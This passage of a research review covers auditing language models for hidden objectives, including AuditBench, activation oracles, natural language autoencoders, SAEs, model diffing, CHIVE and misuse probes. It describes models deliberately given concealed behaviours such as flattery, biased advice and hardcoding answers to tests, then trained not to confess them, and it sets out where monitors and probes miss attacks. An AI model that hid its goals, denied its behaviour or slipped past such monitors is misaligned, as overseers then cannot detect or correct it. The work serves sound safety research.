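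An explanation that wins the game may also be hard to verify in a real audit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* contrasts NLA training with the usual standard in interpretability, which is to change an internal state and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For example, researchers thought a model was using the concept "Texas" to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced that concept with "California", the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The chocolate experiment in round one met this standard. Winning in round three didn't require such a test, because the grader already knew the true objective. An auditor who doesn't know the objective would need to add a test like this, for example by checking whether removing the supposed idea of reward-model bias stops the model from adding chocolate.

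### What one model organism can establish

The third round shows that a language decoder can sometimes reveal a hidden objective that other tools miss, without access to the data that caused it. The sample contains only one hidden objective, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen with other models. Running an agent hundreds of times gives a precise win rate, but only for this model.

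Two black-box methods did worse on the Llama replica than on the original model, even though the hidden objective was the same. The continuation method worked in 11.4% of samples on the original model but revealed almost nothing in the replica after adversarial training. The success rate of another method from round one, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, fell from 1.2% to nearly zero. If only one model had been tested, the conclusion about black-box methods would have depended on which one it was.

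White-box tools can be just as sensitive to how researchers train a model organism. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven methods to train 61 versions of two small open models with about a billion parameters each. Every version had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about military matters. The researchers tried to make versions with the same quirk show it about equally often, so that a tool couldn't succeed on one just because its behaviour was more obvious.

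The success of activation oracles and three other white-box methods still varied widely with the training method, and the pattern differed between quirks and between the two base models. Blending the quirk into a model's original training data often made it harder to detect than adding it afterwards. Training a fresh model on replies from a model that already had the quirk usually made detection much harder still. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because they gave so little usable signal. The study gives good reason to expect that the NLA's win rate would also change with the training method, but it can't show how, because it didn't include NLAs and Haiku 3.5 is far more capable than the models it used.

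Marks and colleagues trained their model on made-up documents that gave the objective a name, a source and a list of examples, which probably made it easy to put into words. A misaligned model that develops an objective through reinforcement learning may never have read a description of it, so its NLA would have no ready-made phrase to use. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and therefore interprets the results cautiously.

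Reusing one model also makes it a worse test. Bricken and colleagues developed their agent on the same game they used to evaluate it, and warn that this may have made the results unrepresentative. By the third round, researchers had chosen the layer and the grading rules when they already knew the hidden objective. They also had to look for an auditor that hadn't been trained on descriptions of the game, which will get harder as those descriptions spread into new models' training data.

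Finally, a game whose only model has a hidden objective can't measure false alarms, because an agent that accused every model of exploiting reward-model biases would always win. In a later blind game, Anthropic asked a human auditor, working with an AI agent, to pick out the three models in a group of five that had been trained to sabotage work. The other two were benign, so accusing all five would have produced two false alarms.

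## Benchmarks of many models with planted behaviours

A result from one model organism may hold only for that organism, so researchers have also run audits on large collections of them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. SAEs hardly helped an AI agent find these behaviours, and activation oracles helped only on some kinds of model. Other studies cast doubt even on the favourable results, because the way researchers plant a behaviour can make it unusually easy to read from activations.

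### How the behaviours got into the models

All 56 models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost every conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one group of models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that hardcodes the answers to the tests.

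The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For transcript training, they used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For document training, they wrote 40,000 made-up reports of evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, much as Anthropic did for its model with a hidden objective.

Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked. Transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and document-trained ones on about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model imitates replies that another language model has edited to remove the confession. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid, and suppresses confessions more effectively.

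The first KTO models had an accidental flaw as well as the planted one. In about 11% of their training pairs, the target reply was a user's message, so the models sometimes wrote the user's next turn. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.

### The agent and its tools

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and change the model's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten predictions and succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. Each configuration gets 896 runs, 16 per model. Wrong predictions aren't penalised if one is right, and every model has a planted behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms either.

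Four of the extra tools are black-box. The agent can write the opening words of the model's reply (prefilling), have the model write the user's side of the conversation, or have it continue plain text. The agent can also read the findings of Petri, an automated auditing program. Three more tools are "scaffolded" versions of the first three, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. The remaining five are white-box, and two of these use steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it writes.

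| White-box tool | What the agent receives | Result compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Labels of the most active latents at layer 50, after filtering | Little benefit on any kind of model |
| Logit lens | Words decoded from layer 50 | Little benefit on any kind of model |
| Activation oracle | Five descriptions of each token's activation at layer 40 | Better on 8 of 14 behaviours in document-trained SFT models |
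| Steering towards confession | A steered and an ordinary reply to each message | Better on 8 of 14 behaviours in document-trained SFT models |
| Steering towards honesty | The same | 22.3% success overall, against 35.5% |

On document-trained models with SFT, the average success rate was 40.2% with chat alone and 46.9% with the five white-box tools, but the tools varied widely. Steering towards honesty scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four averaged about 51%. If the SAE and the logit lens stayed close to the 40.2% baseline, the oracle and steering towards confession would have averaged roughly 60%.

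These results did not hold for the other models. On models trained on transcripts with SFT, agents succeeded about 34% of the time with or without white-box tools. On KTO models, white-box tools lowered agents' success rate by 3.5 points after document training and 3.8 points after transcript training. The transcript-trained KTO models were the hardest group: 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best added only 2.1 points.

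The scaffolded black-box tools performed best overall, with success rates of 52% to 58%. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) later outperformed every tool in the benchmark by adding weights that make a model report its own learned behaviours. Like the black-box tools, this method does not read activations.

AuditBench favours decoders over SAEs. The clearest case is a document-trained SFT model that is sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the oracle. With the SAE, it saw latents about AI governance and criticism of government, then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the SAE and oracle scores may be somewhat inflated. All 12 had been trained with SFT not to confess, which could help explain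 why the tools did worse on KTO models.

The design also removed much of what makes each white-box tool useful. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools return a fixed report on 50 generic prompts. An agent that suspected a behaviour involved Anthropic researchers could not run the SAE on a message from one, or ask the oracle about it, because the oracle always answered the same default query. The scaffolded tools accept hints and produce new material on each call. Behaviours that need a special trigger may never have appeared in the activations that the white-box tools read, and none of those tools helped with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. AuditBench therefore compares interactive black-box tools with fixed reports from white-box tools, and letting the agent choose the prompts could narrow the gap.

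### The tool-to-agent gap

To develop their tools quickly, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested them without an agent. They told a language model what the planted behaviour was, showed it a tool's output, and asked whether that output would point an investigator towards the behaviour. Some tools that produced good evidence by this standard did little to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

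For example, in the models that hardcode test answers, the SAE found active latents with labels such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding, but didn't check whether the model was writing code that merely returned the expected answers. The connection is clear to anyone who already knows the hidden behaviour, but an interest in programming contests is compatible with dozens of others, from inserting bugs to boasting about its skill, and the agent couldn't tell from the label which to test.

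The gap has other causes too. Agents often don't use helpful tools. They never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools can also distract agents. Models steered towards honesty often produce false confessions of faults, and the agent then uses its limited effort investigating them. Black-box evidence can be distracting in the same way. For example, agents reported sycophancy when Petri's summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic.

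Because of this gap, an SAE's low score may reflect the auditor interpreting its output more than the SAE itself, as with the small auditors in the secret-keeping tests. A decoder that writes whole sentences has already done some of the interpretation, which may be part of its practical advantage. If so, that advantage would shrink with a better auditor, and Sheshadri and colleagues do expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. We can't tell from tests with one agent how much of the SAE's deficit would remain with a better one.

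### Describing the difference between two models

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can subtract its activations from those of the fine-tuned model and study only the difference. This is called model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a tool for it, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). At each of the first five token positions $j$, they average the difference over 10,000 unrelated web texts $x$:

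$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big]$$

Patchscopes and the logit lens turn $\bar\delta_j$ into words. Adding a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations makes the model write text that resembles its fine-tuning data. An agent reads the words and the text, questions both models, and states what the fine-tuning was for.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced ADL with an activation oracle in the same set-up. They made six models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Such data can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad advice starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. For each fine-tuned model, they gave the oracle the difference between its activations and the original model's on a request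 for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They asked the oracle, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" and gave ten of its answers to the agent.

Both tools scored about 2 out of 5, slightly better than agents that could only chat with the models. A score of 1 means no valid information, and a 2 means roughly naming the subject of the fine-tuning, such as medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. A 3 requires a hint that something is off, and a 5 requires a clear statement that the training was unsafe and may have misaligned the model.

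Karvonen and colleagues doubt that higher scores were possible, because they had mixed in 50% ordinary chat data and only one of the six models still showed emergent misalignment. This explains the lack of scores of 5 better than the lack of scores of 3, because the models still gave bad advice in the fields they were trained on. An agent that suspected medical training could have asked a medical question and judged the answer.

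The oracle, a general tool, and ADL, a specialised one, scored about the same. The oracle was not trained on activation differences and needed no adjustment, while ADL's steering strength had to be tuned over about 100 trial outputs for each task. This modestly supports the prediction that general decoders can match tools built for a single job. The test included no SAE. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has since applied NLAs to the same kind of data.

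### The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Minder and colleagues thought ADL's success showed that the model organisms were too easy, and did not present it mainly as good news for interpretability. They tested 33 model organisms, including models with false beliefs, models trained on bad advice and Taboo models. An agent with ADL and five questions to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, and in 82% with ADL and no questions. Without ADL, an agent with 50 questions identified it in 39%.

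These differences came from texts unrelated to the planted behaviour. One model had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and its activation difference on random web text still decoded to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by representing cake whatever the input.

To test this, they restored the original model's value along the direction $\bar\delta$ and left everything else in the activation as it was:

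$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

The fine-tuned models then predicted their own fine-tuning data worse. Two of the three predicted ordinary text better, as would be expected if the constant signal were a side effect of narrow data. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because replacing almost any direction disturbed the model.

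The proposed remedy is to dilute the training data, with ordinary web text in these experiments and with chat data in other work, including that of Karvonen and colleagues. Adding one part web text to ten parts false documents weakened the traces considerably. At equal parts, agents with ADL no longer averaged above 2 out of 5. But dilution can also weaken the planted behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces vanished with the smallest amount of web text and the model's belief in the false facts also declined, so the traces may have vanished partly because the behaviour was weaker.

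AuditBench applies the remedy only to its transcript-trained models, which saw equal amounts of planted and ordinary conversation. Its document-trained models learned from documents about PRISM-4. The white-box tools helped only on the document-trained models, as we would expect if that training left readable traces. But traces can't be the full explanation, because scaffolded text completion, which doesn't use activations, succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document-trained SFT models. Document training seems to make a behaviour easier to find with almost any method.

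### Same behaviour, different training

Szablewski and colleagues compared 61 small models whose quirks they had matched in strength. In these models, diluting the data with an equal amount of other data no longer dependably made the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, dilution made the quirk clearly harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

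Distillation, which trained a fresh model from a different family on the replies of a teacher model with the quirk, had a much larger effect. An investigator using oracles found the quirk in 41.1% of trials on directly trained models and 16.3% on distilled ones. The rate fell to 5.6% when the teacher had learned its quirk by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. One possible reason is that the distilled model is trained only on replies in the teacher's normal writing style, not on the unusual, narrowly focused data used to train the teacher.

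Chance seems to matter much less. Shuffling the order of the training data barely changed the results for the false cake-baking facts, the only quirk the researchers tested this way. The training methods that gave the most readable organisms also differed between interpretability tools. So an oracle's score of 40% on one collection of organisms can't be compared with an SAE's score of 20% on another unless both collections were trained in the same way.

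Careless training can also make a model organism harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked model organisms for damage to their general abilities, a concern that *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* also raises. On 19 of Szablewski's models, the logit lens recovered the quirk better from organisms that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and more conversational skill (0.61). Some models trained with added chat data had lost conversational quality, and Wang and colleagues advise against adding such data by default. Szablewski and colleagues report that their chat data contained many duplicates, which may have contributed to the damage.

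Wang and colleagues prefer to train with DPO and then blend the weights of the finished organism with those of the original model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

A lower $q$ restores more of the original model but weakens the behaviour. Closeness to the original is only a proxy for realism, so it is still uncertain whether the result resembles a naturally misaligned model.

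### Which tools the bias favours

Suppose that narrow fine-tuning adds the same trace $\delta$ to every activation $h$. Model diffing benefits most, because the subtraction removes $h$ and leaves $\delta$ by itself. A linear probe on the fine-tuned model gives

$$w^\top(h+\delta) + b = (w^\top h + b) + w^\top\delta$$

so every score moves by the same amount and the AUROC stays the same.

The trace shifts SAE latents in a similar way, but the ReLU can hide the shift. If a latent for AI regulation is normally at −5 before the ReLU on unrelated text and the trace adds 2, its output stays at zero. Even a latent that becomes active must rank above many others before an agent sees its label. An oracle reading the same activation has no such cut-off and may detect a weak but constant signal, particularly since it can combine many tokens.

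The evidence partly supports this. Szablewski and colleagues found that, for the planted preference for Italian food, the results of oracles reading activation differences varied greatly with the training method, while those of oracles reading ordinary activations stayed roughly constant. SAEs gave little valid signal on their models. In AuditBench, the oracle's score rose much more than the SAE's on the models that were easiest to audit. Narrow fine-tuning therefore doesn't help all tools equally. It probably exaggerates the lead of decoders over SAEs, though no study has varied the training method while giving both tools equally good access to the same models.

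The comparison between the oracle and ADL is safer from this bias, because both read the same differences. Their absolute scores are not.

Damage to a model with a planted behaviour can also bias a comparison against black-box tools. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of 720 models that follow planted decision rules, found that asking a model matched or beat every white-box method when the model's explanations were faithful. Its models without explanations had learned to answer only yes or no. When Wang and colleagues asked one for its reasons, it gave none, but they could still question a retrained version with the same rule. An auditor of a real chatbot could usually ask for a reason, though the answer might be false.

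Diffing tools gain the most from readable traces, but they require a suitable earlier version of the model, which many audits lack. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural earlier version to compare against. When Minder and colleagues applied their method to ordinary chat training, they found little or no readable trace.

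## Predicting the behaviour of unmodified models

Model organisms behave oddly because they were trained to, but ordinary models also behave oddly, usually for unknown reasons. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects thousands of these natural oddities and tests whether an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE helps an AI agent predict which changes to a prompt would affect them. None of the tools helped, as an agent that only read the conversation predicted the outcomes equally well.

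The testers had no reason to want this result, because Adam Karvonen led the development of activation oracles and his three co-authors, including Samuel Marks, had worked on both oracles and NLAs.

### From an odd reply to a tested cause

The researchers call their method CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It starts by sampling replies. For the tool comparison, they gave each model 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 replies to every prompt. One user had asked for an explanation of a script that animates rain. The script includes a function that picks a random whole number:

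$$\mathrm{randomNum}(\mathrm{max}, \mathrm{min}) = \lfloor u \cdot \mathrm{max} \rfloor + \mathrm{min}$$

Here $u$ is a random number that is at least 0 and less than 1, and the brackets mean rounding down, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

Claude Opus 4.6 then screens the replies for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour, it writes a yes-or-no question that another model can answer from a single reply. In this case, the question is whether the reply puts the top of the range near "max". The question then stays the same, so the researchers can measure the behaviour the same way after every edit. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies.

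In the third step, an agent investigates the cause by running about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies and measures the rate again. When it renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake fell to 1 of 30 replies. The agent's explanation is that parameter names suggesting a range mislead Gemma, even though Gemma works through the arithmetic correctly just before it states the wrong range. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only investigations with high scores.

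Karvonen, Ong and colleagues score the tools only on the measured results of the edits. They don't treat these explanations as ground truth, because the agent may have missed part of the cause.

### How an edit becomes a true or false claim

Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. If $r(x)$ is the rate on the original prompt and $r(x')$ the rate on the edited one, the size of the change is

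$$\Delta = |r(x') - r(x)|$$

The claim counts as true if $\Delta$ is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. The researchers discard everything in between, because 30 replies give only a rough estimate. For two rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/30}$, or about 13 points. Applied to the randomNum experiments, the thresholds give these results:

| Edit to the prompt | Replies with the mistake | Change in points | Possible claim |
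|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | True |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% | 67 | True |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | 43 | Discarded |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | Discarded |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | 13 | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | 7 | False |

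Each investigation supplied up to two true and two false claims. The false ones were plausible, since the agent had considered each worth testing. The researchers removed claims with a vague cause, edits that changed several things at once, and results that a second agent couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

### Five calls to a tool

The predictor is an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. It reads the conversation and one claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition it sees nothing else. In the other conditions it can also make up to five calls to one tool:

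- With the activation oracle, the agent picks a stretch of the conversation and asks a question about the activations there.
- With the NLA, it picks up to 32 tokens per call and gets a description of the activation at each.
- With the SAE, it picks up to 32 tokens per call and gets the labels of the 15 most active latents at each.

The tools are read-only because editing the prompt would let an agent run the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict, and changing the activations would come close to that. This rule excludes an important use of SAEs, switching latents off to test whether they help cause a behaviour.

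On Gemma-3-27B, the four conditions were almost level:

| Evidence | AUROC | Accuracy on true claims | Accuracy on false claims | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 63% | 81% | 72% |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 66% | 77% | 72% |

The accuracies for the oracle and the SAE, and all the overall figures, are approximate because they come from rounded figures for how often each tool changed the agent's answers. On Qwen3-8B, the agent reached an AUROC of 0.81 from the conversation alone, and again no tool improved on that.

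The tools changed the agent's answer on 8% to 16% of claims, most often from "this edit matters" to "it doesn't". This made the agent less accurate on true claims and more accurate on false ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. With the NLA, the agent became more likely to reject any claim, but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

### Attempts to make the tools work

A null result like this could come from using the tools badly, so the researchers tried many variations. They allowed 2, 5 or 10 calls per claim, and 16, 32 or 64 tokens per call. The change in AUROC was between −0.012 and +0.004 at every setting, and no confidence interval excluded zero. For short conversations, they gave the agent the NLA's descriptions of every token at once so that it couldn't miss the important ones, but this didn't help. They revised the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5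 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. Restoring the claims they had filtered out and letting Qwen3-8B reason before it replied also made no difference.

They also replaced the predictor with models from other companies. GPT-5.5 scored 0.819 without tools and between 0.809 and 0.812 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.793 without tools, 0.784 with the oracle, 0.746 with the SAE and 0.654 with the NLA, although the same NLA output barely affected Opus and GPT-5.5. An auditor's ability to ignore misleading text may therefore matter as much as the choice of tool, as it did for the small auditors in the secret-keeping tests.

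The prediction was that trained decoders would beat SAEs, but the two tied at zero. This doesn't suggest that SAEs are as good as decoders in general, because neither could have shown an advantage on this task.

### Why the tools didn't help

In a true claim, a cue in the prompt causes a behaviour. According to Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, the tools nearly always describe the cue and the behaviour, which the agent can already see in the conversation, but hardly ever the connection between them. A judge model checked every NLA description that the agent requested for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the causal link for only three (0.6%). Checking every token in the conversation raised the figure only to 1.2%, so poor choice of tokens doesn't explain the result.

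Vaguer hints were more common. A second judge, who didn't know which claims were true, found at least one supporting hint for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These hints alone predicted the answer with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to the agent's prediction from the conversation improved its AUROC by only 0.001.

The NLA helped on randomNum. One description read "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases the agent had to interpret what the descriptions left out. Asked for a small model to build a chatbot with, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't write text. The claim was that Gemma would change its answer if the prompt required replies in natural language. No description mentioned whether a model could write text, so the agent correctly concluded that adding this requirement would have no effect.

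The same inference failed elsewhere. Given a tabloid headline about a *Gilligan's Island* star who "gave the crew more than expected", Gemma wrote a story about secret charity work. The NLA's description of the word "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television programme, and the agent took this as a sign that the word didn't matter. But replacing "crew" with "fans" removed the charity work from the story.

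A separate test of two published NLAs found a similar gap. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* examines whether their descriptions reveal the effect of pressure on a model's answer. The descriptions identified the model's answer with an AUROC of 0.992 and the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of 0.814, but they identified whether the pressure had changed the answer with an AUROC of 0.601.

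This gap is understandable because neither kind of decoder is trained to predict the effect of an edit. An NLA's description only has to help reconstruct one activation from one prompt, and none of the oracle's training tasks involves changing a prompt.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues leave open whether the activations contain the causal information. If they do, training the tools on CHIVE's data might help them extract it. Otherwise, researchers would have to study the model's weights or trace its computation from step to step.

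The diagnosis also explains why the same kinds of tools did better on model organisms. In a Taboo model, an investigator can look for a concept that is active when the assistant starts its reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. Natural behaviours usually provide no such clue. For example, the words "max" and "min" cause Gemma's mistake, but they don't stand out from the rest of the conversation.

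### How much the null result covers

Nobody needs a tool for this task, because anyone who can run the model can also test the edit directly. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues use it as a stand-in for questions with no known answers, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. In their blog post on the study, they note that most CHIVE behaviours are simple, like a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would give the tools more to detect. The researchers still conclude that causal claims based on these tools' outputs should count only as suggestive evidence.

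In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Marks wrote that he considers the test fair and the result evidence against the tools, but that he had never expected interpretability to be most useful here. CHIVE obtains its answers by editing prompts, so it leaves out what he sees as the strongest case for interpretability, in which researchers can't create the data they need.

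He did think the tools could have helped with some of the claims. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its written reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. A tool could have shown that the model was attending unusually strongly to the first item. Another commenter suggested that there may be little to find in such cases if the model has simply learned that lists of shows tend to start with the best one.

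It is also unclear how much higher the score could go. Some edits may be unpredictable without running them, so 0.81 could be close to the maximum. A second experiment suggests at least some room for improvement. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour. On new, unfiltered claims, the trained models scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus did from reading the same conversations. On the filtered claims, which the main tool comparison used, neither clearly beat Opus. The trained models don't seem to have benefited from special access to their own activations, because a different model trained on the same claims did just as well.

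CHIVE tests only whether a tool can help choose between hypotheses that someone has already proposed, so a tool gets no credit for suggesting new ones.

### Asking an oracle about ordinary reasoning

A few months earlier, in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked oracles questions directly rather than through an agent. They used the published oracles for Qwen3 models and mostly studied Qwen3-32B as it reasoned through problems.

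| Task | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer to a sum before the model writes it | Repeats a few numbers, such as 10 and 12 | |
| Recognise a verdict that the user's opinion has changed | AUROC about 0.55 to 0.60 | Linear probe: 0.77 on its own training data |
| Identify the fact that a puzzle leaves out | At most 1 of 54 | |
| Explain why the model is about to change course | About 5% correct, specific and hard to guess from the preceding text | |
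| Choose the reason for a change of course from four options | 66% | Language model reading the same tokens: 47% |
| Predict the next and previous tokens (F1 score) | 0.38 and 0.45 | Language model reading the same tokens: 0.30 and 0.20 |
| Notice weak steering towards the concept "pirate" | Notices it before the text changes | Language model reading the text: notices nothing |

The first three tasks are the ones where text inversion can't help, and the oracle failed at all of them. In the missing-fact task, for example, the researchers took neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from replies to complete puzzles and inserted them into replies to versions that lacked a necessary fact. The oracle therefore received activations from the same words in both situations. Its answer on whether anything was missing was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and for 59% of the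 complete puzzles the answer was that something was missing.

The successes were mostly on tasks close to the oracle's training. The multiple-choice result is also weaker than it looks, because the oracle got only about three more of the 15 questions right than the language model. The steering test fits the pattern in model organisms, because the hint of pirates did not come from the conversation.

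The oracle's answers were often useless even when they were roughly on topic. A judge model rated 49% of the oracle's responses as vague or generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which applies to almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often made up. When a model was working on a puzzle about melting ice cubes, the oracle reported that it was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

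### Two ways to be right without reading the model's state

The oracle partly succeeded at explaining why the model changed course, so Jakkli and colleagues checked for text inversion. They rewrote the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to reconsider, but kept the words at the point of measurement the same. The oracle correctly gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases. All eight answers repeated a keyword from just before that point, which the oracle could have recovered as text.

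The other confound is the oracle's own knowledge. Qwen models have learned about events that the Chinese government censors, but they often refuse to discuss these events or give false answers about them. An oracle used to find out what such a model is withholding is itself a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already has the same knowledge.

Jakkli and colleagues checked this by asking the oracle the same questions without giving it any activations. Across three questions on each of three subjects (Falun Gong, Tiananmen and the detention of Uyghurs), the oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 cases with activations and 7 of 9 without. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation also detected it in 5. Nine questions are too few to rank the methods, but they show that a correct answer on these subjects is not evidence that the oracle read the activations. The oracle also revealed censored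 facts more readily without activations, which suggests that its training had partly undone the model's censorship.

The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this no-activation control for all future tests of oracles. However, the control addresses only prior knowledge, not text inversion.

### The developers' reply

In June 2026, researchers including Karvonen and Nanda responded in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026). They agree that oracles are vague and often make things up, and they changed the training to reduce both problems. But they argue that some of the tests made the original oracles look worse than they were.

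Their main objection concerns yes-or-no questions. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy is close to chance even when the probability they give to "Yes" is informative. On a version of the task about users' opinions, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83.

This doesn't fully settle the matter, since Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUROC, and theirs was at most 0.60. The two results would be compatible if the earlier figure came from the oracle's final answers instead of its probabilities. With only two possible scores, the AUROC reduces to

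$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR} + (1 - \mathrm{FPR})}{2}$$

where TPR is the share of positive cases that get a "Yes" and FPR the share of negative cases that do. An oracle that always answers "No" would score exactly 0.5, whatever its probabilities. The difference could also come from the models or the details of the task. If 0.83 is right, the oracle may be about as good as a linear probe here, but only a test of both on the same new examples could confirm that.

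Bauer and colleagues also think that the oracles received too few activations. On a task about why Qwen3-8B changes course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. The higher score is still low, but it beat Qwen3-8B's score when that model answered the same question from the full text. The post version of *Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests that the missing-fact task may be impossible for any oracle, because the model may not represent the gap in the puzzle at the words that the oracle reads.

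The reply also describes a stricter control than removing the activations. Bauer and colleagues trained a copy of the model to answer the same questions as an oracle, but gave it the full text that had produced the activations. This copy performed about as well as the oracle. They ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held across tasks, an oracle could still show where in a model information is present, but a monitor would do just as well reading the text.

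## Use in safety audits and live monitoring

Developers already use these tools on commercial models, mostly for different purposes. Linear probes and their close relatives screen conversations for misuse, because they use little enough compute to run on every message. SAEs and language decoders help researchers investigate odd behaviour before a model's release, when a team can spend hours on a single conversation.

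### Probes that screen live traffic

Google has put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini, drawing on experiments by Kramár and colleagues. They trained probes to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with language models that read the same prompts as text. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. The test prompts were of different kinds from the training data, and the long harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

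| Monitor | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed attacks rewritten as narratives | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
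| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The simplest probe averages over all tokens, so it misses nearly every attack in a long prompt. A probe that uses a moving average catches them but flags one harmless long prompt in seven. The selected probe, which combines attention weights with a rolling mean over ten tokens, works on long prompts even though the researchers trained it only on short ones. An attention probe trained on long prompts had a similar weighted error, 2.38%, but cost 22 times as much to train.

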